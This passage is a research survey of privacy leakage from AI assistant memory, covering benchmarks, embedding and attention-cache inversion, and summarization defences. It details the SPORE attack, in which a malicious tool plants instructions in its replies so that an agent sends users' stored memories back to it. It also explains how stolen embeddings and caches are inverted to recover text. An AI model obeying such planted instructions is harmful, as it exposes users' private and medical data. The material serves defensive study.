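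### Tools that draw memories out

Agents often have good reasons to send personal details to outside services. An agent booking a medical appointment, for example, may need to send the patient's condition to the clinic's booking tool. *Isolated but Exposed* shows how a tool's developer could exploit this. Its attack, SPORE, assumes that the developer publishes a useful tool, such as a weather service, and later changes the tool's responses. The developer does not need access to the memory database or the victim's password.

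The attack works because the agent uses a tool's reply as its next input. The system retrieves memories related to that input, so the tool can influence which ones are retrieved. The reply can also include instructions for the model to send those memories back the next time the agent calls the tool.

A simple version of this attack performs badly. If every reply from the tool repeats the same instruction, that instruction also affects the search, and different topics keep retrieving the same records. Agent frameworks also tend to allow only 5 to 20 tool calls per request, and the agent calls the tool only when the user asks for something it provides. SPORE therefore gives the instruction once and relies on the agent's short-term memory, its record of the current session, to retain it. Later replies contain only topics, chosen to steer the search away from records already obtained. Before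 reaching the call limit, the tool leaves an instruction that restarts the process in later conversations.

The researchers filled the victim's memory with 200 records from either medical or everyday conversations. The table shows the share that SPORE extracted from an agent running on GPT-5 mini.

| How often the user's requests called the tool | Medical records | Everyday conversations |
|---|---|---|
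| 200 times | 80.0% | 57.5% |
| 20 times, with the instruction lasting only within a session | 47.0% | 44.0% |
| Once, with the instruction saved to long-term memory | 76.5% | 69.0% |

The paper describes the 80.0% result as having no limit on triggers, which are user requests that call the tool. The best earlier attack, adapted to work through a tool, extracted 30.0% of the medical records under the same conditions, and MEXTRA extracted 3.0%.

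The last row is the most worrying, because it shows that one use of a bad tool can be enough. But the result depends on favourable conditions, since the user made 200 further requests, all related to the routine topic under which the tool had filed its instruction. When the later requests had little to do with that topic, the share fell to 42.0%. The attack was also fairly conspicuous. In the first condition, the medical agent properly answered only 61.5% of the user's requests, and a user whose assistant failed that often might well stop using the tool.

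The researchers also built test agents on two commercial platforms, Dify and Coze, with Mem0 as the memory. SPORE extracted between 29.5% and 67.5% of the records, depending on the platform and the condition. The researchers did not attack ChatGPT or Claude. A tool that requires users to sign in may also receive a token that identifies them, which would let an attacker attach names to the stolen records. *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the opposite case, in which a user extracts the documents behind a tool.

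As with other planted instructions, separating users does not help, because the victim's own agent makes the request. Telling the model not to transmit private data reduced the share extracted in the first condition from 80.0% to 32.5%, and having a second model check tool replies for hidden instructions reduced it to 54.0%. Both defences rely on a model to recognize malicious text, and the attacker can keep rewriting the text until it passes.

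*Isolated but Exposed* recommends extending separation to tools, so that a weather service could never receive a medical record, regardless of the model's output. Someone would have to sort the memories by sensitivity, and a booking tool that needs the diagnosis would still get it, but no single tool could obtain every stored memory. Goel and colleagues argue that the memory system should itself control what it releases and treat every agent that queries it as untrusted, because agents use whatever helps them finish their tasks and can be manipulated by the content they read.

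### True facts in the wrong setting

An assistant can reveal private information without being attacked. A patient might ask it to write to a landlord about a late rent payment, and the letter might explain that the patient has been adjusting to lithium. This is true, and the patient did tell the assistant, but the landlord should not learn it. Research on this problem draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that privacy depends on whether information is shared according to the norms of its setting. Under this theory, the assistant could appropriately mention the lithium in a letter to a pharmacist.

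*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested what assistants leak from memory using ten invented people, each with about 147 stored facts. Each person had about 46 writing tasks, such as applying for a bank loan or explaining symptoms to an emergency room. GPT-5 judged which facts each task needed and which would be inappropriate to reveal, answering as three types of people with different attitudes to privacy. *CIMemories* kept only the judgements on which all three agreed. For a typical task, about 7 facts were necessary and about 84 were inappropriate to reveal.

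The violation rate is the share of facts that the model revealed at least once in a task where they did not belong. Completeness is the share of needed facts that it included. The table gives results for six of the eight models, with five attempts at each task.

| Model | Violation rate | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
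| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69% | 58% |

Some disclosures were egregious. One message to an employer's benefits office included the case number of a divorce, and another to an emergency room mentioned a withheld bonus. Models usually picked the right general subject but were poor at choosing which details to share. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office, it included 82% of the necessary financial facts but also revealed 14% of those it should have left out.

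The violation rate grows with use because it counts a fact as soon as it slips out once. If a model reveals a fact with probability p in each response, and responses are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in n responses is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1%, the chance of at least one leak is 33% after 40 responses. GPT-5's measured rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and to 25.1% when it attempted each task five times. The 9.6% figure is closer to what users would experience, since people seldom send five versions of the same letter.

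The test's design affects these figures. The prompt included instructions to take the memories into account and write a complete message, which may have encouraged models to include too much. However, the judge counted a fact only if it appeared in full in the message, so the figures exclude hints and partial disclosures. The people were fictional, with unusually eventful lives, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

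PersistBench tests conversations between an assistant and its user, with no third party involved. It counts a failure when memories from one part of a person's life distort an answer about another. Across 18 models, failure rates ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3, with a median of 53%. These rates don't represent everyday use, because the benchmark uses cases selected to be hard for models and counts a failure if any of three answers goes wrong. The harm also differs from that in CIMemories. An irrelevant mention of a patient's diagnosis in a recipe tells the patient nothing new, although it would reveal the diagnosis to anyone looking over their shoulder. *HUSH-Bench* (2026) focuses on this kind of case, testing whether an assistant brings up sensitive history when the user's request gives no reason to.

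Assistants may leak information partly because developers train them to be helpful and to use the information they have. *BenchPreS*, which tests whether models apply a user's saved preferences in messages to other people, found that the models best at following preferences also applied them more often where they did not belong. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that harmless additional training can make a model worse at selecting which memories to share. For instance, a model trained further for helpfulness might mention a user's inheritance dispute in a visa application.

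### Why discretion is hard to add

Telling a model to be cautious helps only somewhat. When Mireshghallah and colleagues told GPT-5 to share only what was strictly necessary, violations fell, but so did completeness. Adding more inappropriate facts to the memory raised violations without improving completeness, which is a reason to store less.

Filtering the memories before the model sees them involves a similar trade-off. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a filter that let in only memories whose embeddings were sufficiently similar to the question. At the strictest setting, failures from irrelevant memories fell from 50% to 0%, but the assistant failed to use helpful memories properly in 97% of the cases that called for them, up from 20%. Using a second model to choose the memories had smaller effects. Failures from irrelevant memories fell to 31%, while failures to use helpful ones rose from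 19% to 27%. The trade-off isn't absolute, since models differ in how well they handle the same memories. Without any filter, Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 18% of the irrelevant-memory cases and 2% of the helpful-memory cases, while GPT-4o failed on 13% of the irrelevant-memory cases and 53% of the helpful-memory cases.

Separating users doesn't prevent these leaks, because the memory belongs to the person making the request. A useful boundary must consider who will receive the answer. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes one that applies before a memory enters the model's input, and *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) proposes authorization throughout a memory's life. ChatGPT users can do something roughly similar by hand, by keeping separate project memories for different subjects.

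Goel and colleagues tested rules of this kind in a layer placed between the agent and its memory. Rules about what the agent could recall reduced inappropriate disclosure but made the agent less helpful. Both these rules and rules about what to store made the agent harder to mislead with planted memories. The layer can release or withhold whole entries because each is a separate piece of text. Compression could make this kind of leak worse. If a system compressed a year of conversations into a single adapter, there would be no lithium entry to withhold, and the model would have the diagnosis available when writing to the landlord.

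### What providers keep, and for how long

Mireshghallah and Li compiled the providers' terms for conversations in autumn 2025, and some may have changed since.

| Provider | Usual period | Longer periods |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 days for users who opt out of training, 5 years for others | Up to 2 years for conversations flagged as unsafe, and up to 10 years for those on which the user gave feedback |
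| OpenAI | Up to 30 days for temporary chats | Indefinitely, where security or legal reasons apply |
| Google | 18 months by default | Up to 3 years for conversations that staff have reviewed, and up to 6 months in encrypted backups after deletion |

xAI users can stop future training on their data, but the company cannot remove what its models have already learned. At Anthropic and OpenAI, giving feedback, such as pressing a thumbs-up button, allows the company to train on the whole conversation even if the user has opted out.

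A memory made from a conversation is a separate record, so it may remain after the conversation is deleted. Citing OpenAI's help pages, Rojas (2026) reports in *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* that a memory summary can remain for 30 days after the chat it came from is deleted. Someone who wants an assistant to forget a diagnosis therefore has to check the saved memories as well as the chat history.

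Even deleting the right entry may not be enough if other entries depend on it. A patient could delete the entry about lithium but leave one about regular blood tests to check lithium levels. Goel and colleagues test corrections and deletions using 100 sets of related facts. The user asks the agent to change one fact and delete another, and the agent answers the same questions before and after. A deletion counts only if the agent knew the fact beforehand. The test checks only the agent's answers, so it can miss a fact that the agent no longer mentions but that is still in its database, where a thief could find it.

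## What can be learned from a stolen vector index or attention cache?

A thief who copies a memory bank usually gets readable text, because most systems store it next to the embeddings. Some operators keep the text on their own machines and send only the embeddings to a database company, assuming that nobody can read them. But researchers have recovered word for word short texts from embeddings, and almost every word of much longer texts from attention caches.

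### Turning an embedding back into text

Let e = φ(x) be the embedding that a model φ computes from a text x. There is no formula for running φ backwards, but anyone who can use the model can check a guess, because the right text produces the right numbers. The thief therefore looks for the text whose embedding is most similar to the stolen one:

x̂ = arg max cos(φ(x), e)

Here cos is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The thief cannot try every possible text, so they need a way to improve a poor guess. According to *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026), an attack published in 2020 recovered 50–70% of the words in a sentence, but not their order.

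Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, introduced an attack called Vec2Text that recovers whole sentences:

1. A trained network reads the stolen embedding and writes a first guess.
2. The thief embeds the guess with the same embedding model.
3. The thief subtracts the guess's embedding from the stolen one, which shows how far off the guess is and in which direction.
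4. A second trained network takes both embeddings, the difference and the wording of the guess, and writes a corrected version.
5. The thief repeats steps 2 to 4 until the similarity stops rising.

In one example, the hidden text was a sentence about the German glass artist Nabo Gass. The first guess, with a similarity of 0.85, had the right name but the wrong birth date and town. The third was missing only a comma, and the fourth matched exactly.

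Morris and colleagues tested the attack on 32-token Wikipedia passages embedded with an open model, GTR-base. None of the first guesses matched the passage exactly. After 50 rounds of correction, 41% matched, and the share rose to 92% when the attack pursued several candidate corrections at once. With the OpenAI embedding model of the time, the full attack recovered 60.9% of web passages of about 32 tokens but only 8% of passages of about 81 tokens.

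Names were easier to recover than whole notes. In a test on clinical notes cut to 32 tokens, the attack recovered 26% of the notes exactly but 89% of the patients' full names. The names were fake ones that other researchers had inserted into anonymized notes. The attack did worst on specialized medical terms such as "hypoxic", so a thief might learn whose note it was without learning every clinical detail.

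Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tried Vec2Text on newer commercial models, using texts of 60 to 80 characters, or about a dozen words. Ignoring capitalization, it recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts and 24.5% of general ones from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, and 31.6% and 18.5% from Mistral's model. The health prompts were not clinical notes, and many may have been easy to guess because they followed stock patterns such as "What are the symptoms of". But the attack used only five rounds of corrections and pursued one candidate at a time. Pursuing several had raised exact recovery two- to sixfold in the 2023 tests, so a more thorough attack would probably recover more.

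None of these experiments used texts as long as the passages in a typical document store. OpenAI's file-search tool, for example, represents 800 tokens with 256 numbers. Elaasar and Lopes attacked lists of 1,536 numbers that each represented about a dozen words. Morris and colleagues tested nothing longer than 128 tokens, and at that length roughly half to two-thirds of the reconstructed tokens matched the original. The psychiatric clinic's letter might therefore be fairly hard to recover from its two embeddings. An assistant's memory entries are much more exposed, because an entry such as "on lithium since March for bipolar disorder" is as short as the texts that researchers have recovered exactly.

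### Thieves with fewer resources

Vec2Text needs a separate pair of networks for each embedding model. Morris and colleagues trained theirs on up to 5 million passages, which took about two days on four graphics processors. Embedding that many passages cost around $35 at 2023 prices, which would deter few thieves.

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025), in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, removed the need for most of this preparation. In their attack, ZSinvert, an ordinary language model generates possible next words for a text, and the attack keeps the partial texts whose embeddings are closest to the stolen one. It then prompts the model for sentences similar to the best result and searches again. A correction model, trained once for use with any embedding model, combines the attempts into a final version. The attack took 90 seconds per 32-token passage on one graphics processor.

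ZSinvert is less exact than Vec2Text. Across four embedding models, it scored between 50 and 60 out of 100 on token F1, which measures the overlap between two sets of tokens, regardless of order. In a test on Enron emails, GPT-4 classified more than 80% of the reconstructions as leaking information about the original. The test was lenient because any information counted, but one garbled reconstruction still showed that the recipient had been promoted to MD.

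Both attacks require access to the embedding model to check guesses. Without it, a thief can train an imitation from a small leaked set of texts and their embeddings, as *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024) showed, but the results are much poorer. With OpenAI embeddings, the attack had a ROUGE-L score of 0.22 on one set of short texts and 0.13 on a set of news items. *ALGEN* (2025) needs only a few leaked samples, while earlier attacks used between 100,000 and 5 million. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) describes how to translate embeddings from one model's format to another's without matched pairs. A thief could use this to convert embeddings from an unfamiliar model into a format they already know how to invert.

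Hiding the name of the embedding model is a weak defence. Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026), in *Embedding Inference Attack*, identified a system's model from a list of candidates by sending queries and seeing which documents came back. They ran the same queries through each candidate and eliminated any that returned a different set. The attack requires a copy of the document collection, so it works on a search tool for public documents but not on a private archive. In such a search tool, the sensitive embeddings are those of users' questions. Even without this attack, a thief can try all the popular models, since there are only a few and many operators use one of them.

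Adding random noise to the embeddings does not stop every reconstruction attack. In a test by Morris and colleagues, a small amount made search about 2% worse and reduced Vec2Text's reconstruction score to 13% of its original value. But Vec2Text had not been trained on noisy embeddings, and ZSinvert still works with the same amount of noise. Another proposal multiplies every embedding by a secret number. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that a thief can undo this by rescaling each embedding to length 1.

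### Three attacks on an attention cache

A stored attention cache contains much more information than an embedding. It holds a key and a value for each token at every layer of the model. The value is the content that the token contributes when the model processes other tokens, and the key helps determine how much weight that content gets. The cache of a 1,200-token letter has separate entries for all 1,200 tokens at every layer, while the vector index has one list of numbers for each passage.

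In *Shadow in the Cache*, Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who has both the cache and the model's weights. A cloud company could have both even if the model runs on protected hardware, because caches are often too large for the protected memory and spill, unencrypted, into ordinary storage. The researchers tested three attacks on 1,000 real chat prompts.

The first attack solves the equations that produced the cache. The model computes a token's value v by multiplying the layer's input x by a known matrix W, so the attacker can reverse the multiplication:

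v = xWᵀ, and therefore x = v(Wᵀ)⁻¹

At the first layer, x comes directly from the model's vocabulary table, so the attacker can look up the token. The attack recovered the prompts perfectly from LLaMA-7B. It fails at deeper layers, where x mixes information from several tokens. It also fails on most newer models, because they save memory by using shorter keys and values, which leaves the attacker with fewer equations than unknowns. It recovered nothing from Llama 3.1 8B.

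The second attack, a collision attack, works forwards and needs the cache of only one layer, which can be any layer. For each position, the attacker runs candidate tokens through a local copy of the model and compares the resulting cache entries with the stolen one. The right token matches much more closely than the others, so the attacker adds it to the recovered text and moves to the next position. To save time, the attack tries the most likely tokens first and stops when one stands out from its batch. Searching only the most likely eighth of the vocabulary cut the average time on Llama 3.2 1B from about 5 seconds to 2 and kept 96% of the accuracy.

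The basic form of this attack scored between 0.36 and 0.84 on ROUGE-L, depending on the model and layer. One wrong token can make the rest wrong, because later guesses depend on the text recovered so far. An attacker who can also feed known text to the target system and inspect the resulting cache can calibrate how close a match should be. With that calibration, the attack scored at least 0.98 at every layer tested on all five models.

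The attacker needs the target model or a closely related one. When the target was a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B and the attacker had only the original, the calibrated attack scored 0.87 at the first layer but 0.12 at the middle layer. Using LLaMA-7B to attack Llama 2 7B recovered almost nothing.

In the third attack, the thief loads the complete cache into the model and adds the instruction "Repeat the previous content." The model then continues as if it had just read the victim's text. The same method extracts documents from chatbots. The attack averaged only 0.42 on ROUGE-L, but it needs only one run. Luo and colleagues argue that it would also work on caches from which the system has deleted the less important entries, because the general meaning remains.

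An attention cache can reveal a name that does not appear in the cached text. In a test in *KV-Repurpose* (2026), a family name appeared only in text that the model had read before the cached segment. When the researchers reused the segment's cache without that earlier text, the model revealed the name in 35 of 100 cases. It never revealed the name when the earlier text had not contained it. A clinic that caches an anonymized letter should therefore process it separately from anything that identifies the patient.

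A shared cache can leak prompts without being stolen. PromptPeek, an attack described in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026), lets an ordinary user reconstruct other people's prompts by detecting when the system reuses a stored cache. Luo and colleagues consider the attack impractical on systems that store tokens in blocks of 16, because the attacker would have to guess all 16 tokens at once.

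### KV-Cloak and how it failed

Luo and colleagues designed a defence, KV-Cloak, that scrambles the cache in a way the system can quickly reverse. It replaces each block of keys K, which has one row per token, with

K′ = S P (K + A) M

P shuffles the rows into a new random order for every block. S and M are secret matrices that mix the rows and columns. A is a secret marker made of unusually large numbers, which the system can find and subtract when it needs the cache again. The system can leave the rows shuffled, because attention gives the same result in any order. KV-Cloak treats the values the same way. A block of 16 tokens has about 21 trillion possible orders, and Luo and colleagues argued that having so many makes the secrets infeasible to work out.

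KV-Cloak reduced the output of all three attacks to roughly the level of random text and left the models' accuracy essentially unchanged. It took 15.4 milliseconds per gigabyte, or 0.45% of the time needed to compute the cache, while standard encryption took about 3,000 milliseconds in the same unoptimized test. The secret matrices for Llama 3.1 8B took up 898 kilobytes. Adding random noise instead cut the reading-comprehension score of Llama 3.2 1B from 46% to 26%, and the calibrated collision attack still recovered nearly all of the text.

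In November 2026, Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Shuffling Fails*, broke KV-Cloak by sending the system a prompt that repeats one token many times. All the first-layer values in a block are then identical, so shuffling them changes nothing. Only the marker moves, and because it occupies a single row, the attacker sees just 16 different versions of the block instead of 21 trillion. Subtracting one version from another cancels the repeated token:

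Cᵢ − Cⱼ = (sᵢ − sⱼ)aᵀ

Here Cᵢ and Cⱼ are two scrambled versions, sᵢ and sⱼ are columns of the secret matrix S, and a is the marker. The attacker can work out S and a from these differences, and then M, because the repeated token is known. KV-Cloak includes the marker because repeated text would otherwise make shuffling useless, but the marker made this attack possible.

With these secrets, the attacker can unscramble other people's caches and look up each row in a table of first-layer values for every token in the vocabulary. Yi and colleagues recovered every token in the complete blocks of 3,000 real prompts, on eleven models, but not the order within each block. A language model used to restore the order put 29% of tokens in the right position and got only 1 of 602 prompts entirely right. Even without the order, a block containing the tokens for "bipolar" and "lithium" could still reveal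 a patient's condition. When the attackers knew the rest of a request and had 100 candidates for a password, card number or similar detail, they picked the right one 97.5% of the time.

The attack works only if the system scrambles the attacker's prompt and the victim's with the same secrets, and the attacker can read both caches. When Yi and colleagues changed the secrets without repeating the attack's first stage, recovery fell to 0.4%. Someone who only finds an old disk therefore can't use the attack, but a cloud operator could, and so could a thief who used the service as a customer before copying its caches.

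Yi and colleagues propose encrypting the cache instead. For prompts of up to 767 tokens on Llama 3.1 8B, their system took between 103 and 555 milliseconds to protect a cache and between 37 and 494 to restore it. KV-Cloak took about 33 milliseconds to protect a cache and about 51 to restore it. The delay from encryption could be noticeable in a chat, but the protection doesn't depend on the number of ways to shuffle a block.

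### Do hidden states determine the text?

The success of these attacks raises the question of whether a model's internal numbers always identify its input. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that they almost always do for standard language models. Their theorem concerns the hidden state at the last token, the list of numbers from which the model predicts the next one. If r(s) is that state for a prompt s, then with probability one

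s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s) ≠ r(s′)

so no two prompts produce the same state. The theorem assumes that the model's components are smooth functions, that its parameters start at random values, and that training takes a finite number of ordinary gradient steps.

Nikolaou and colleagues prove this by treating the squared distance between the states of two different prompts as a function of the model's parameters. This function is real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), so it is either zero for every choice of parameters or zero only on a set that a random choice has no chance of landing in. They rule out the first possibility by constructing one choice of parameters that gives the two prompts different states. They then show that training can't move the parameters into the set where the distance is zero. In experiments with 100,000 prompts and about 5 billion comparisons, they found no two prompts with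 the same state.

They also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the text. Like the collision attack, it works through the prompt token by token, trying candidates until one reproduces the observed state. It recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small exactly, in 28 seconds on average. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) reports that another attack recovered a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens, more than three times as long as the clinic's letter, from a middle layer of Llama 3 with a token F1 of 86.88.

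SIPIT needs the hidden state of every token. Under the theorem, the last state alone is enough to identify the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues offer no efficient way to recover the prompt from it. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also distinguishes between having a single correct answer and being able to compute it. For example, a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, is practically unique to that file but doesn't let anyone reconstruct it. Someone who already has a copy of the file can still use the hash to confirm the match, and a hidden state can be used in the same way to test whether a suspected document is the right one.

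The theorem does not cover shorter representations that discard information. Many different letters could lead to the summary "on lithium since March", so the summary does not identify the letter. Embedding models often average over the tokens of a passage, and *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2025) notes that different texts can then share an embedding. The theorem also does not show that soft tokens or adapters determine the document, because a separate compression or training process produces them. Two states that differ in theory may also become identical once a system stores them with limited precision. This did not happen when Nikolaou and colleagues reduced the precision of the model's weights.

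A lossy representation can still reveal private text. Vec2Text reconstructs short texts well from their embeddings, even though there was no guarantee that each text's embedding was unique.

### How the storage forms compare

| What the thief copies | What else the thief needs | Length of text tested | What the thief recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text or a summary | Nothing | Any | Everything in it |
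| Embedding (Morris and colleagues) | Use of the embedding model and a trained inversion network | About 32 tokens | 61–92% of texts exactly |
| Embedding, same attack | The same | About 81 tokens | 8% of texts exactly |
| Embedding (Zhang and colleagues) | Use of the embedding model | 32 tokens | Token F1 of 50–60 |
| Embedding (*Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack*) | A leaked set of texts with their embeddings | Short texts | ROUGE-L of 0.13–0.22 |
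| One layer of an attention cache (Luo and colleagues) | The model's weights and a calibration run | Real chat prompts | ROUGE-L of 0.98 or more |
| Attention cache protected by KV-Cloak (Yi and colleagues) | The model's weights and a prompt scrambled with the same secrets | Up to 767 tokens | Every token in complete blocks, but not the order |
| Hidden states of every token (Nikolaou and colleagues) | The model's weights | 20 tokens | 100% of texts exactly |

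The studies used different texts and measures, so their scores are not directly comparable, but the differences are too large to be explained by this alone. A thief who has the model can recover nearly all of the text from forms that keep separate numbers for every token. An embedding compresses the whole passage into one list of numbers, and exact recovery falls quickly as the passage gets longer. Soft tokens fall somewhere in between, since they represent a document as a few dozen vectors rather than a single vector or several thousand.

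## Does storing summaries instead of full text reduce leakage?

An assistant that stores short summaries instead of whole conversations leaks far fewer exact strings, such as access codes, and loses little accuracy. Facts are much less protected, because a good summary keeps them. Many agent systems already summarize their records periodically, as *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes, mainly to stop the store from growing. Summarizing retrieved passages only at answer time leaves the full text in the store. Storing summaries can also limit what someone who steals the store obtains, provided the operator deletes the original text.

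### Planted secrets

The most direct test is in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*. The researchers took 500 cases from LongMemEval, a benchmark of long chat histories with questions that require remembering the user. They planted three canaries in each history by adding lines in which the user reveals a "private session token" such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829. There are about 5.6 billion possible codes, so a model would be very unlikely to guess the right one.

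The researchers stored each history as the user's full messages, as a list of key personal facts, or as one sentence per session. For each query, the system retrieved one, three or six entries. The attacker used the study's three probes, which ranged from asking outright to posing as a developer.

Each cell in the table gives the canary extraction rate, then the share of ordinary questions about the user that the agent answered correctly. Both are averages over the number of entries fetched. LoCoMo is a second benchmark, with longer histories.

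| Model and test | Full text | Key facts | One sentence per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, 500 LongMemEval cases | 73% / 57% | 29% / 52% | 27% / 50% |
| GPT-4o mini, 500 LongMemEval cases | 70% / 59% | 28% / 54% | 2% / 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 100 LongMemEval cases | 68% / 63% | 24% / 51% | 8% / 48% |
| Gemma 3 12B, 50 LoCoMo cases | 82% / 26% | 30% / 22% | 21% / 22% |

Storing key facts instead of full text cut extraction by about 60% on the two main models and lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. One-sentence summaries nearly eliminated extraction on GPT-4o mini, but with Gemma they were barely better than key facts. The researchers attribute the difference to GPT-4o mini leaving codes out of very short summaries. An operator therefore can't assume that a shorter summary is safer without testing the model that writes it.

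With full text, fetching more entries made answers more accurate but also let the attacker extract more. Going from one entry to six raised Gemma's accuracy from 46% to 66% and extraction from 47% to 90%. With summaries, extraction on LongMemEval stayed the same however many entries the system fetched. On LoCoMo, which has longer histories, extraction still rose from 20% to 34% with key facts.

The type of question also no longer mattered on Gemma, where all three probes extracted 28–29% of the codes from key-fact memories. This suggests that summarizing protects a secret only by leaving it out, and that any of the probes can extract a code that remains in the summary. GPT-4o mini never answered the developer-mode probe, even with full text, because it had been trained to refuse such requests.

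To compare storage forms at equal leakage, the researchers used a combined score. For each leakage rate a that an operator might tolerate, PR\*(a) is the best accuracy that any setting achieves without exceeding it. The score averages this over all possible values of a:

score = ∫₀¹ PR\*(a) da

Storing key facts instead of full text raised Gemma's score from 0.27 to 0.39. But the score weights all leakage tolerances equally, including those no clinic would accept. Gemma's entire 0.27 with full text comes from tolerances of 47% and above. If an operator allowed at most 10% leakage, neither full text nor key facts would qualify on either main model, and only GPT-4o mini with one-sentence summaries would.

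### Deleting the original but not the summary

Summaries also create a second copy that the user has to delete. In 50 of the cases, the researchers deleted a canary code and then repeated the attack. When they removed the code only from the original messages, it could still be recovered from the key-fact summary in 21% of cases on Gemma, the same rate as with no deletion, and in 22% on GPT-4o mini. Recovery fell to zero when they rewrote the summary from the cleaned messages, deleted the affected entry, or replaced the code with a redaction mark.

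This is easy to fix if the system records which messages each summary came from. But the test covered only the agent's answers. When the system cleaned only the original text, it left the old embeddings unchanged, and someone who stole them might still reconstruct short secrets. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents*, a November 2026 survey, describes the clean-up of such derived copies as still uncertified in agents that keep updating their memory.

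### What a summarizer keeps

A summarizer tends to drop random codes but keep diagnoses and debts, so these low extraction rates don't carry over to meaningful secrets. The deletion test has the same weakness, since it would count a diagnosis as deleted if the agent paraphrased it.

The study's accuracy figures are evidence of this. When the researchers checked individual facts in Gemma's answers, recall of facts that could be paraphrased was 44% with full text and 43% with key facts. Recall of facts that required an exact string fell from 40% with full text to 37% with key facts and 32% with one-sentence summaries. The small loss of accuracy is good for the user, but it means that most of the personal facts are still available to an attacker.

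Developers write their summarizing instructions to produce this result. In *MEMOIR* (2026), a memory system for agents, the prompt instructs the model to write one short sentence for each fact or relationship, including those that appear only when several entries are connected. Given the psychiatric clinic's letter, such a system would probably store "The patient has bipolar disorder" and "The patient takes lithium" as separate lines, which are easier to search for than the letter.

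ChatGPT's saved memories show what a commercial summarizer has kept in practice. OpenAI said in its documentation that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asked. But in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) found health information in the saved memories of 35% of participants. About 7% of all entries contained data in categories that EU law specially protects, which include health.

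In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) compared 179,057 donated ChatGPT conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan with 7,051 memory entries made from them. Health information appeared in 21% of the conversations and 41% of the memory entries. In both, 3.6% posed a high risk to privacy. The memory entries sometimes turned temporary complaints into lasting traits. For example, a question about a cough became an entry about a "persistent dry cough". Another entry recorded outpatient treatment for opioid addiction.

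The 41% overstates the danger, because the study scored more than half of those entries as carrying no privacy risk. Many held only details such as age or occupation. The comparison also doesn't follow the same conversations before and after summarizing, since most conversations produced no memory entry. OpenAI has since replaced this version of memory. Still, the data show that highly sensitive facts survived summarizing, which the canary test could not have detected.

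### Facts that become sensitive together

Summarizing can also bring scattered facts together. Suppose a user mentions an appointment date in one session and a booking code in another, and in a third comes across a public directory that lists the code as a counselling programme. No single session reveals that the user is in counselling, but the three together do.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, built 288 invented cases of this kind and ran them through six memory systems. They then gave the agent an ordinary task that did not require the secret and told it not to volunteer unnecessary private facts. The agent revealed the complete secret in 22.9% of cases with the full history in its input, and in 5.9% to 13.9% with retrieved memories, depending on the system.

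Most of the sensitive details were still in storage. The system that discarded the most kept the service, place and date together in 60% of its stores, and the other five kept all three in nearly all of theirs. The lower disclosure rates therefore came partly from what the system retrieved and how the agent used it, rather than from the details having been removed. An attacker who asked for the details directly might obtain many more of them, but the experiment did not include one.

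The benefit was also uneven, since each system had between 1 and 15 cases in which the agent revealed the secret from memory but not from the full history. Some of these may be chance differences between runs, but a summary that joins two facts does save the model from connecting them itself. Yang and colleagues found that removing the clues that connected the records could prevent disclosure even when every sensitive detail remained visible. The results don't isolate the effect of compression, because at least one of the six systems also keeps the original conversations.

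### Removing names and rewriting records

An operator could tell the summarizer to leave out anything that identifies the person. *How Private are Language Models in Abstractive Summarization?* (Hughes, Ma and Aletras, 2024) tested this on 74 hospital records with invented identities inserted. Summaries written by doctors leaked only the patient's gender, through a few pronouns. GPT-4o leaked no names but 12.4% of location details, while Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek's chat model each leaked 2% of names. Summarizing first and then anonymizing protected identities better than anonymizing first. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but a personal assistant's memory is already tied to its owner's account, so removing the name adds little privacy there.

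For a shared collection, such as past consultations that help a medical chatbot advise new patients, operators can go further and replace each record with an artificial one. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Privacy Issues in Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) via Pure Synthetic Data*, did this in two stages. In the first, one model extracted key points, such as symptoms, medical history and treatment options, and another wrote a new patient-doctor conversation from them. In the second, a reviewing model compared the new conversation with the original and listed privacy problems, and a rewriting model revised the conversation until the reviewing model found none. The process cost about a third of a cent per record.

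With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 250 targeted queries extracted 75 pieces of the targeted information from the original medical conversations. Simple paraphrasing reduced this to 42, the first stage alone reduced it to 12, and both stages together reduced it to zero. Paraphrasing did not reliably reduce leakage, and on Llama 3 8B it raised the number from 7 to 17.

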